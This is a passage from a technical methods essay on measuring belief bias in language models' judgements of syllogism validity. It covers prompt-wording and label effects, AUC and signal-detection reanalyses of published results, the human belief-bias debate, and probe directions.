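In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the answer offset moved away from zero in either direction. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the size of the offset was −0.93, where −1 would mean that ranking the configurations by accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by offset size. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the model was. Changing the wording could switch the same model from answering YES to everything to answering NO to everything.

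A strong correlation is partly inevitable, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test. The more informative result is that the ranking of the arguments changed much less than accuracy did. Across the 18 meaningful configurations for Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy ranged from 87% to 92%, while AUC ranged only from 0.954 to 0.968. Most of Qwen3-4B's apparent sensitivity to wording came from shifts in the threshold, because the standard deviation of its accuracy across configurations fell from 10.7 percentage points to 2.2 once each configuration had its own fitted threshold.

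SmolLM2-1.7B seems to be an exception. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across configurations, about as widely as its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 71%. Villuri and colleagues report that AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy within each model, so the ranges for SmolLM2 may include results for the arbitrary symbols. Even so, a weak model may not rank arguments the same way under every wording.

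A threshold fitted on one wording is only partly useful for another. Qwen3-0.6B scored 81.0% with a threshold fitted on the same wording. With thresholds from other wordings, it scored 77–83% where the offsets were similar and 63–75% where they differed by two standard deviations. Anyone who fits a threshold on a pilot prompt should refit it after editing the question.

### Reversed bindings

Qwen3-4B's AUC of 0.03, mentioned earlier, came from the arbitrary symbols, with "B" meaning that the conclusion followed. The model distinguished valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly but attached the letters to the wrong verdicts.

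With the right binding, the margin is the constant lean plus the part that varies with the argument, $b + e(x)$. With the binding reversed, it is

$$m(x) = b - e(x).$$

The fix is to multiply the margins by −1. This reverses the order of every pair of arguments, so the AUC becomes one minus its former value. Here that is $1 - 0.03 = 0.97$, close to the model's 0.979 with YES and NO. Moving the threshold changes $b$ but not the minus sign, so even the best threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

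Whether to make that repair depends on the claim being made. The reversed scores are good evidence that the model computed something closely related to validity, but they are no evidence that it can report its verdict in the requested format, because anyone following the instructions would have read almost every answer the wrong way round.

The reversal may come from a habit of using A for the affirmative or more favourable option. Jang and colleagues found that A worked better than B as the affirmative label for judging entailment, correctness and safety, which fits this explanation. But their average AUC with B as the affirmative label for entailment was still 0.767, so complete reversal is not typical.

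A model can also reverse the binding for only some arguments. Suppose it distinguishes valid from invalid arguments perfectly but swaps the labels at random on a share $r$ of them, and its margins take only two values, one for each answer. A valid argument then scores above an invalid one with probability $(1-r)^2$ and ties with it with probability $2r(1-r)$. Counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUC} = (1-r)^2 + r(1-r) = 1-r.$$

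If $r$ is one half, the AUC is 0.5, the same as for a model that can't distinguish valid from invalid arguments. An average over several models can hide reversals in the same way. Jang and colleagues also had models judge whether proposed answers to questions were correct, with "No" meaning correct. The AUC was 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.80 for Qwen2.5-14B. The averages near 0.51 in the table above therefore don't show that every model performed at chance.

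### Reversing the question

Negating the question is a way to check for a bias towards "yes". A model that always answers "yes" will contradict itself when asked whether a conclusion follows and then whether it doesn't. When Villuri and colleagues reordered the options for Qwen3-0.6B, it still answered YES every time. When they negated the question, it answered NO 40 times, and its accuracy fell to 38%.

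Accuracy fell below chance because 32 of the 40 NO answers were for foils, where the correct answer was now YES. These figures imply a test of about 200 trials, half of them foils. The model would then have answered YES to 68 of 100 foils and 92 of 100 valid conclusions, giving $68 + 8 = 76$ correct answers. It was more likely to say NO to a foil than to a valid conclusion, as though the negation weren't there. Accuracy alone wouldn't reveal that the result combines a strong lean towards YES with a reversed binding.

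Some, but not all, larger models handle negation better than smaller ones. Jang and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was "incorrect" instead of "correct". On trivia questions, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's AUC from 0.838 to 0.432 but barely changed Qwen2.5-14B's, which went from 0.855 to 0.853. On entailment, negating the question lowered the four-model average from 0.864 to 0.627.

If a model does understand both versions, they can separate its judgement from its preference for a word. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* uses this method for moral judgements, and it carries over directly. Let $q_1$ be the share of arguments that the model calls valid when asked "Is this valid?", and $q_2$ the share it calls valid, by answering "no", when asked "Is this invalid?" Then

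$$s = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{2},$$

where $s$ is the rate of "valid" verdicts averaged over the two wordings and $k$ is the lean towards "yes". If a model answers "yes" to 70% of the arguments in the first case and to 50% in the second, then $q_1 = 0.7$, $q_2 = 0.5$, $s = 0.6$ and $k = 0.1$. Computing $s$ separately for valid and invalid arguments gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate less affected by the preference for a word. A model that ignores the negation would make $k$ look like a lean when the real problem is comprehension, so the AUC for each polarity needs checking first.

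Any negation should be in the property, as in "Is this invalid?", and not in the form of the question, as in "Doesn't this follow?" English speakers who think the conclusion doesn't follow could answer the second question with either "No" or "Yes, that's right". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* compared the opening "yes" or "no" of a reply with the verdict in the same sentence, for eight recent models in six languages. Under a fixed rule for interpreting the opening word, the two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The judgements that the models expressed in full sentences hardly changed.

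### Three prompts that keep the same label words

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested every model with three versions of their validity prompt. For immediate answers, the versions differed as follows:

| Version | Task | When to answer "valid" | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | evaluate the argument's "logical validity" | the conclusion logically follows from the premises | Is the reasoning valid or invalid? |
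| Following | determine if the conclusion follows logically from the premises | it does | Is the argument valid or invalid? |
| Soundness | judge the argument's "logical soundness" | the argument is "logically correct" | Is this argument valid or invalid? |

All three versions use the same label words, put "valid" before "invalid", and don't reverse the question, so comparing them tests only the effect of phrasing.

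The soundness version also names a property other than validity. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, which makes it unsound, so a model that took "soundness" literally should reject all such arguments. The scorer would count these rejections as errors on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, just as it would count belief bias. The phrase "logically correct" doesn't make clear that the question is about validity, because this version never mentions whether the conclusion follows. The problem is less serious in the step-by-step version, which includes an instruction to consider whether the conclusion "necessarily follows".

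Average accuracy hardly depended on the version. For immediate answers, its standard deviation across the three versions was between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points for each of the ten models. The hit rate for unbelievable conclusions varied much more, with a standard deviation of up to 10.5 points. For six of the ten models, the highest and lowest of these hit rates differed by more than 10 points.

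Qwen3-8B varied most. The paper gives its results for the validity version, along with the mean and standard deviation for all three. Since each rate is a whole number of arguments divided by 75 to 120, these figures are enough to work out the other two sets of results, though not which version each belongs to:

| Share called valid | Validity version | One other version | Remaining version |
|---|---|---|---|
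| Valid, believable | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Invalid, believable | 20.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 70.1% | 89.7% | 65.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 4.9% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Average accuracy | 86.0% | 87.6% | 82.8% |

The hit rate for unbelievable conclusions differs by 24 points between the last two columns, while the results for believable conclusions are almost the same. A single shift in the threshold would not normally produce this pattern. The change in wording seems to have affected the threshold for unbelievable conclusions in particular, so phrasing can change the apparent amount of belief bias with little effect on accuracy.

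The Qwen3 models sampled their answers from the predicted probabilities, so some of this variation may be due to chance. But Qwen2.5-32B always gave its most probable answer, and its hit rate for unbelievable conclusions still ranged from 52% to 69%.

No model rejected nearly all the valid, unbelievable arguments in one version while accepting most of them in another. The models therefore didn't apply the strict definition of soundness consistently. The word may still have had a smaller effect, which separate results for each version would show. Changing only "soundness" to "validity" would be a cleaner test.

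### Earlier evidence on wording

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, used a small number of labelled examples to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested more than 30 prompt templates and 13 sets of answer words. The choice of answer words mattered more than the meaning of the prompt, and models often learned as quickly from misleading or irrelevant templates as from sensible ones. The evidence was more mixed for models trained to follow instructions and tested without examples.

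Changing a prompt's formatting can affect results even when the wording stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied formatting such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they found differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference across 53 tasks and 320 formats was 56 points and the median was 6.4, so the often-quoted 76 points is an extreme case.

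Later work repeated the finding with other kinds of change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of specifying the output format, using four models, seven tasks and 140,000 replies. Sensitivity differed sharply between models. Much of the difference in accuracy came from whether a program could read the answer, and forced choice would remove that part of the effect.

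Changing the label words can also show whether a finding depends on them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures how adding "right?" to a question changes how often models agree. With yes/no answers, 49 models agreed clearly less often, and 48 of them still did when the letters A and B replaced the words, balanced for which letter meant yes. But among models that agreed more often, some of the largest increases almost disappeared with the letters. Phi-4's fell from 24 points to 6, and Qwen-2.5-72B's from 16 to zero. This is a reason for validity studies to repeat any surprising result with a second pair of labels.

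### A crossed design

To separate the four choices, an experimenter can give the same arguments to the model in every combination of them. A workable version uses three phrasings and three label pairs:

| Label pair | What varies, besides the three phrasings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | two orders, two polarities | 12 |
| Valid/invalid | two orders | 6 |
| A/B | two orders, two bindings | 12 |

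With 1,200 arguments, the 30 configurations need 36,000 prompts, which is manageable when the model only has to compute the logits for one token.

For the letters, order and binding must vary separately. "A for valid, B for invalid" can become "B for invalid, A for valid", which changes only the order, or "B for valid, A for invalid", which changes only the binding. Suppose that a preference for the letter A adds 1.0 to the logit of A and a preference for the first option adds 0.3 to whichever letter comes first. For an argument whose margin would otherwise be 0.5 in favour of "valid", the margins are:

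| | "Valid" listed first | "Valid" listed second |
|---|---|---|
| A means valid | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| B means valid | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The average of the four is 0.5, so both preferences cancel out, but only if the model binds the letters correctly. If it reverses the binding in the second row, averaging also removes the evidence about validity, and a model with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.03 would appear unable to judge validity. The AUC therefore has to be calculated for each configuration before any averaging.

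Some experimenters instead choose the binding at random for each argument, as Chen did for the A/B prompts. This stops a fixed letter preference from favouring one verdict overall, but it adds noise to the ranking. For example, if d′ is 1.5, a letter preference that randomly adds or subtracts one standard deviation lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. Showing every argument with both bindings and averaging the two margins avoids this loss.

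The experimenter should first orient the margins so that a higher score always means "valid", then report the AUC, the offset and the acceptance rate in each of the four validity–believability cells for every configuration. The effect of one choice is the average difference between configurations that match on everything else. For example, the effect of replacing yes/no with A/B on a result $R$ is the mean of

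$$R(\text{phrasing}, \text{A/B}, \text{order}, \text{mapping}) - R(\text{phrasing}, \text{yes/no}, \text{order}, \text{mapping})$$

over the phrasings, orders and mappings. A mapping here is a binding for the letters and a polarity for yes/no. These aren't quite the same manipulation, so the comparison is cleanest for the ordinary mappings, where "yes" and "A" mean valid. The range across configurations belongs beside the mean, because a reader can't tell from the mean whether a different prompt would have changed the conclusion.

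If the study needs one main prompt, the experimenter should choose it using arguments outside the test set, because picking the best of 30 prompts on the test arguments would inflate the score. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results.

If an experiment has room for only four configurations, crossing two label pairs with two mappings would be more informative than testing four paraphrases of one question. In the models tested so far, paraphrasing mostly moved the threshold, which the experimenter can measure and correct, but reversing the mapping can make a high score mean "invalid".

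## What a belief-bias score measures

Studies of belief bias often reduce results from the four combinations of validity and believability to one number. They take accuracy on *congruent* arguments, where logic and belief favour the same answer, and subtract accuracy on *incongruent* ones, where they favour opposite answers. Congruent arguments are either valid with a believable conclusion or invalid with an unbelievable one. Algebraically, the resulting gap equals the difference in how often the reasoner says "valid" to believable and unbelievable conclusions, so a large gap does not by itself show that belief disrupts reasoning.

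### From an accuracy gap to a difference in answers

The derivation comes from Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*. Let $H_B$ and $F_B$ be the hit rate and false-alarm rate for arguments with believable conclusions, and $H_U$ and $F_U$ the rates for unbelievable ones. Giving the cells equal weight, the two accuracies are

$$A_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_B + (1 - F_U)\right], \qquad A_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_U + (1 - F_B)\right].$$

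Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$A_C - A_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(H_B - H_U) + (F_B - F_U)\right] = \frac{H_B + F_B}{2} - \frac{H_U + F_U}{2}.$$

With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, $(H_B + F_B)/2$ is the share of believable conclusions that the reasoner calls valid, and $(H_U + F_U)/2$ is the corresponding share for unbelievable conclusions. The gap is zero when these shares are equal, regardless of how well the reasoner tells valid arguments from invalid ones.

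The content-effect score of Bertolazzi and colleagues is the same quantity. It is the average of two drops in accuracy. The first is the drop on valid arguments when the conclusion becomes unbelievable, which is $H_B - H_U$. The second is the drop on invalid arguments when the conclusion becomes believable, which is $(1 - F_U) - (1 - F_B) = F_B - F_U$.

They interpret a score of 1 as judgements driven entirely by believability and a score of 0 as independence from it. The first interpretation is right, but a score of 0 can arise in other ways. A model that calls every argument valid scores 0, and so does one whose hit rate rises with believability by as much as its false-alarm rate falls. The score also gives equal weight to the four combinations of validity and believability, whatever their size, so a nearly empty cell can distort it. The published averages for Qwen3-4B with three step-by-step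 prompts imply that one prompt produced a score of about −0.50. Accuracy there was 0% on valid arguments with believable conclusions and above 90% in the other three cells, most likely because hardly any replies to the valid, believable arguments contained a readable verdict.

The SemEval competition uses the name "content effect" for something slightly different. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, the score averages two accuracy differences, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible ones. A system that calls everything valid therefore gets 0.5 instead of zero. The competition then ranks systems by

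$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}.$$

The unit matters in this formula because an effect of ten percentage points divides accuracy by 1.10 if entered as 0.10, but by 3.40 if entered as 10. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) interprets a content effect of zero to mean that believability does not influence predictions. Believability may still affect the margins behind the printed answers, even where it does not influence the answers themselves.

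### The same gap without believable content

Rotello and Heit illustrate the problem with two experiments from Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010). In one, people judged syllogisms, accepting 86% of the valid and 61% of the invalid ones when the conclusion was believable, compared with 68% and 32% when it was unbelievable. Accuracy was 0.77 on congruent arguments and 0.54 on incongruent ones, which looks like a typical belief-bias result.

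The other experiment used abstract syllogisms, so no conclusion was believable or unbelievable. The researchers told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were, although both groups saw the same arguments and half of them were valid. Rotello and Heit treated the 85% group's answers as if the conclusions were believable and the 15% group's as if they were unbelievable. The instruction alone produced "congruent" accuracy of 0.74 and "incongruent" accuracy of 0.44, a larger gap than the believable content had produced.

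Such statements can shift a language model's criterion too, as Laubrock found with the stated share of AI-written texts. Experimenters could run the abstract-syllogism test on a language model to see how large a "belief-bias" score the prompt alone can produce.

Misreading the accuracy gap can also mislead researchers about its causes. Several brain-imaging studies found that part of the right prefrontal cortex was more active during incongruent arguments, and the researchers concluded that it resolves conflicts between logic and belief. Some also found that people with more of this activity had a smaller gap. Rotello and Heit object that the gap only shows how much more often a person answers "valid" when the conclusion is believable, so the brain activity correlates with that difference in answers. The same caution applies to Bertolazzi and colleagues' finding that the content effect is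 larger in models whose internal directions for validity and plausibility are more alike. That finding helps explain which answers the models give, but it does not show that these models are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Two models with similar scores

Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B have content-effect scores of 0.348 and 0.418 when they answer at once. The published accuracies can be converted back into counts, which give d′ and the criterion (how well the model separates the two classes, and how reluctant it is to say "valid") for each kind of conclusion:

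| | 32B, believable | 32B, unbelievable | 7B, believable | 7B, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments called valid | 75 of 75 | 53 of 87 | 75 of 75 | 25 of 87 |
| Invalid arguments called valid | 39 of 120 | 2 of 102 | 23 of 120 | 7 of 102 |
| d′ | 2.93 | 2.25 | 3.34 | 0.90 |
| Criterion | −1.01 | +0.85 | −0.81 | +1.00 |

The criterion shifts by almost the same amount in both models, 1.86 in the 32B model and 1.81 in the 7B model, but d′ falls by only 0.7 in the 32B model and by 2.4 in the 7B model. The 32B model's score therefore mostly reflects a shifted criterion, while the 7B model also loses most of its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. The two parts of the score are consistent with this. Believability changes the 32B model's acceptance of valid arguments by 39 percentage points and of invalid ones by 31, compared with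 71 and 12 for the 7B model.

Both models accepted all 75 valid arguments with believable conclusions, which would make d′ infinite. The table therefore uses the log-linear correction in every cell, which turns 75 out of 75 into 99.3%. That figure depends partly on the choice of correction, and a model with a true hit rate of 96% would still accept all 75 about one time in twenty. Using 96% instead of 99.3%, d′ for believable conclusions would be 2.2 for the 32B model and 2.6 for the 7B model. The 32B model would then show no loss of discrimination, but the 7B model's d′ would still fall by 1.7.

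Unequal spreads could also explain the 32B model's rates. Suppose believability moved only the threshold and left the distributions of margins for valid and invalid arguments unchanged. This would reproduce all four of the model's corrected rates if the margins of valid arguments had 0.69 times the spread of those of invalid ones. Cacioli found differences of about that size in models' judgements of facts. For the 7B model, the ratio would have to be 0.20, which is much less plausible. The four rates are therefore good evidence that the 7B model discriminates less well when conclusions are unbelievable, but they don't settle whether the 32B model does.

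The same calculation gives a higher d′ for believable conclusions in all ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, by between 0.1 (Qwen3-32B) and 2.4 (Qwen2.5-7B). One possible reason is that the models saw few valid arguments with false conclusions in training. Such arguments must have a false premise, and Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in the training text have true premises. Having seen few of them would lower the models' hit rate for unbelievable conclusions, which is where Qwen2.5-7B does worst.

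A fall in the score is also weak evidence of better reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the 32B model's score from 0.348 to 0.072 by adding a fixed vector to its activations in one layer, but its average accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. If the model had kept the d′ values in the table and used the best threshold for each kind of conclusion, accuracy would have been about 90%. The vector made the model say "valid" about equally often for both kinds of conclusion, but it either left the thresholds poorly placed or reduced the model's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

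### The dispute over people

For decades, psychologists thought that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. The evidence was the difference $H - F$, which in the first experiment by Evans and colleagues was zero for believable conclusions and 38 percentage points for unbelievable ones. Several theories tried to explain this, for example by proposing that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and look for counterexamples only when a conclusion seems wrong.

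Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged the measure. If people judge arguments on a graded scale of strength, moving the threshold for saying "valid" changes $H - F$ even when discrimination stays the same. With d′ fixed at 1, a neutral threshold gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, a difference of 38 points. A threshold one standard deviation more lenient gives a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 69%, a difference of 24 points. Believable conclusions encourage people to say "valid", so believability can reduce $H - F$ without affecting reasoning.

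Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each validity judgement. Each confidence level acts as a separate threshold, so the ratings trace a curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along a single curve, so the researchers concluded that belief bias is only a response bias.

Klauer and Kellen disagreed in a 2011 reply. They defended a model in which people either detect an argument's status or guess. If people detect validity with probability $D_v$ and invalidity with probability $D_u$, and otherwise guess "valid" with probability $g$, then

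$$H = D_v + (1 - D_v)\,g, \qquad F = (1 - D_u)\,g.$$

Changing $g$ now moves the two rates along a straight line instead of a curve. If $D_v$ and $D_u$ are equal, $H - F$ equals their common value for any $g$, so the older measure would be correct. Klauer and Kellen argued that straight lines fit plain valid/invalid answers well and that belief bias is more than a response bias.

The largest body of evidence favours Dube and colleagues on the average effect. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, allowing for differences between people, syllogisms and studies. Discrimination, on a scale like that of d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. The data raised the odds that this difference was practically zero by a factor of 7.3.

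They also found that the spreads for valid and invalid arguments were about equal in people, so d′ from plain answers is usually good enough. Earlier evidence of unequal spreads came partly from pooling different people's answers. When Trippas and colleagues pooled the data this way, the estimated ratio of spreads for unbelievable conclusions rose from 1.09 to 1.21. The equal-spread assumption did fail in one study of easy syllogisms, where people were close to perfect, so it may also fail for strong language models.

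The average also hides a difference between people. One study had scores for 182 participants on three trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The 111 people who got at least one right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the 71 who got none right, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55. *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013) had earlier found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. So belief seems to change how well some people reason about some problems, even though the average change is close to zero.

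Researchers also disagree about whether people demand less evidence when a conclusion is believable, or whether a believable conclusion makes every argument for it seem stronger. Lowering the threshold for accepting an argument by one unit produces exactly the same answers as raising the apparent strength of every argument by one unit. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by showing some people only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believability changes the apparent strength of arguments, each group should adjust its threshold to the arguments it sees, and the bias should disappear.

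It did not. In an earlier report of the work, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, give the rates for 40 people who saw only believable conclusions and 39 who saw only unbelievable ones:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions only | 82% | 58% |
| Unbelievable conclusions only | 75% | 34% |

Stephens and colleagues infer that people set a more lenient threshold for believable conclusions. This inference depends on people adjusting to the arguments they see, but someone with a fixed idea of what counts as strong evidence might not. The result for discrimination also depends on the choice of statistical model. The simple formula gives a d′ of 0.71 for the first group and 1.09 for the second, but the researchers' fuller model, which also used confidence ratings, showed no difference.

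The question of threshold or strength is simpler for a language model that picks between two label words, because the threshold is always a margin of zero. If believable conclusions get more "valid" answers, their margins must be higher. Experimenters can measure that increase directly instead of inferring it from answers, and they don't need confidence ratings because the margin is already a graded score.

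### A comparison of 14 models

In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues published a comparison of 14 models in which they measured belief bias by the accuracy gap. They argued that Dube and colleagues' criticism does not apply to language models that give only a binary answer. They also preferred accuracy to acceptance rates because percentages correct are easier to compare. Neither argument works, because the underlying scale still exists when a model gives only a binary answer, and the algebra above shows that the accuracy gap is itself a difference in acceptance rates.

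The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, and 12 of the 14 models had a positive one. But valid and invalid arguments are split very unevenly between the two groups in this dataset. The published totals imply 18 valid and 64 invalid arguments in the congruent group, and 58 valid and 20 invalid in the incongruent group. A model that always answered "incorrect", ignoring both logic and belief, would score 78% on the congruent group and 26% on the incongruent group, a gap of 52 points. A model that always answered "correct" would have a gap of −52 points.

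A better comparison is possible with the published results. Poddar and colleagues also scored every answer against believability, and together with the precision and recall for validity this determines how often each model said "correct" for each kind of conclusion. About 47% of the arguments are valid in both groups, so a perfect judge would say "correct" equally often in each. Some of the models show how far the two measures can differ:

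| Model | Accuracy | Published gap (points) | "Correct" if believable | "Correct" otherwise | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | +46.9 | 13% | 7% | +6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | +31.6 | 36% | 24% | +12 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | +28.0 | 18% | 21% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | +12.5 | 56% | 42% | +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | +0.9 | 47% | 47% | 0 |
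| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | 84% | 69% | +15 |

Llama 3.2 3B had the largest published gap mainly because it labelled almost every argument incorrect. Gemma 3 27B answered "correct" 15 points more often for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, but its general tendency to accept arguments gave it the most negative gap, which would imply that it favoured unbelievable conclusions. Across all 14 models, the average difference in "correct" answers is about 5 points, half the published gap. Some of that difference may not reflect believability, because 80 of the 122 conclusions in the unbelievable group contain made-up words.

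### Why strong models score near zero

Four of the 14 models were at least 99% accurate, and their gaps were all below 2 points. Poddar and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have smaller gaps and took this as evidence that better reasoning reduces reliance on belief. That may be true, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If the two groups are equally large and overall accuracy is $a$, the gap is largest when every error falls on an incongruent argument, so

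$$|A_C - A_I| \le 2(1 - a).$$

If a model is 99.6% accurate overall, the gap between its accuracy on congruent and incongruent arguments can be at most 0.8 points when the two groups are equal in size, and slightly more with the unequal groups in this study. The gap was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both scored 100% on congruent arguments, to one decimal place, so practically all their errors were on arguments where belief and logic conflict, but there were too few errors to produce a large gap.

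A small gap at this level still matters to users, because it means that belief rarely leads the model to a wrong answer on arguments like these. It is weak evidence about harder arguments. If believability shifts the margins but they are all far from zero, the answers stay the same until the arguments are hard enough to bring some margins close to zero. When the four cells count equally, an extreme lean towards one answer also pushes the gap towards zero, even in a model that is only 50% accurate.

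### Measuring the margins within each class

Where logits are available, the better approach is to compute the AUC of the margin separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions, along with the mean margin in each class. The AUC shows how well the model separates valid from invalid arguments of that kind, and the difference between the mean margins shows how far believability moves the scores. If valid and invalid arguments are not equally numerous, the mean for a class should be the average of their two separate means:

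$$M_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar m_{\text{valid},B} + \bar m_{\text{invalid},B}\right), \qquad M_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar m_{\text{valid},U} + \bar m_{\text{invalid},U}\right).$$

Dividing $M_B - M_U$ by the typical standard deviation within a cell makes it comparable across models. Three constructed models, with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1 in every cell, show what this adds:

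| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit and false-alarm rates, believable | 89%, 40% | 89%, 11% | 100%, 1% |
| Hit and false-alarm rates, unbelievable | 60%, 11% | 30%, 11% | 99%, 0% |
| Content-effect score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| AUC, believable | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| AUC, unbelievable | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean margin, believable | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean margin, unbelievable | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

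Models 1 and 2 have the same content-effect score. In Model 1, believability raises all margins by the same amount, so discrimination doesn't change. In Model 2, an unbelievable conclusion lowers only the margins of valid arguments, which makes discrimination worse. The mean margin also falls in Model 2, so it needs to be read together with the AUCs. Model 3's score is near zero, even though believability moves its margins by the same amount as in Model 1.

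A single AUC for all the arguments would mix these effects. For Model 1 it would be 0.83, lower than in either class, because it also includes comparisons of unbelievable valid arguments with believable invalid ones, where the shift works against ranking the valid argument higher. The separate AUCs leave out those comparisons, so they resemble the task in which Trippas and colleagues asked people which of two syllogisms was valid, when both syllogisms have equally believable conclusions.

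Researchers who have only answers can still separate the two effects, though less reliably. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues recommend a *probit regression*, which for this purpose has the form

$$P(\text{"valid"}) = \Phi\left(\beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_B B + \beta_{LB} L B\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $L$ is 1 for valid arguments and −1 for invalid ones, and $B$ is 1 for believable conclusions and −1 for unbelievable ones. The coefficient $\beta_B$ measures the shift, and $\beta_{LB}$ measures the change in discrimination. The values of d′ are $2(\beta_L + \beta_{LB})$ for believable conclusions and $2(\beta_L - \beta_{LB})$ for unbelievable ones. The full version also lets the results vary between participants and between syllogisms. For a language model, the noun sets deserve the same treatment, because arguments about the same labradors and dogs are not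 independent pieces of evidence. A study should also publish the count in each cell and the correction it used for rates of 0% or 100%.

None of these measures shows whether an unbelievable conclusion or the false premise behind it caused an effect. Stephens and colleagues reduced this problem by using a made-up word for the term that links the premises. For example, "No drinks are krabbers" and "Some krabbers are beers" imply that some beers are not drinks. At least one premise must be false if all beers are drinks, but a reader who doesn't know what a krabber is can't tell which. If a model's AUC for unbelievable conclusions is low with ordinary nouns but recovers when the linking term is a made-up word, the obviously false premises probably lowered it.

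## Choosing where in the model to read validity

The margin measures the model's last activation along one fixed direction, $u$, which depends only on the two label words. A probe can measure the activation at any layer and token, along any direction, so it can detect information about validity that doesn't affect the model's answer. To use a probe, the experimenter has to decide how to find the direction, which token and layer to read, and whether to train on the correct labels or on the model's own verdicts.

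### Two kinds of probe

Let $h_i$ be the activation for argument $i$ at the chosen token and layer, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the argument is valid and 0 if it isn't. The two usual probes both give each argument the score $w \cdot h_i$, but they find the direction $w$ differently. The *difference of class means* is the average activation for valid arguments minus the average for invalid ones:

$$w = \Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

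*Logistic regression* assumes that

$$P(y_i = 1 \mid h_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

and finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. An activation can have thousands of dimensions, often more than there are arguments, so without the penalty many different directions would fit the training labels perfectly. Villuri and colleagues used penalised logistic regression. The constant $b$ only moves the threshold. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activation and leave $b$ out, which reduces the probe to a direction.

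How well a direction separates the classes depends on the spread within each class as well as on the distance between the means. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within a class, the separation along $w$ is

$$d'(w) = \frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}.$$

The direction $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, called the *Fisher discriminant*, maximizes this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that logistic regression finds the same direction when the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is enough data.

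Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the class means differ by 1 in each, and the standard deviation within a class is 1 in the first dimension and 3 in the second. The difference of means weights both equally, which gives a d′ of 0.63 and an AUC of 0.67. The Fisher discriminant weights the noisy second dimension one ninth as much as the first, which raises d′ to 1.05 and the AUC to 0.77.

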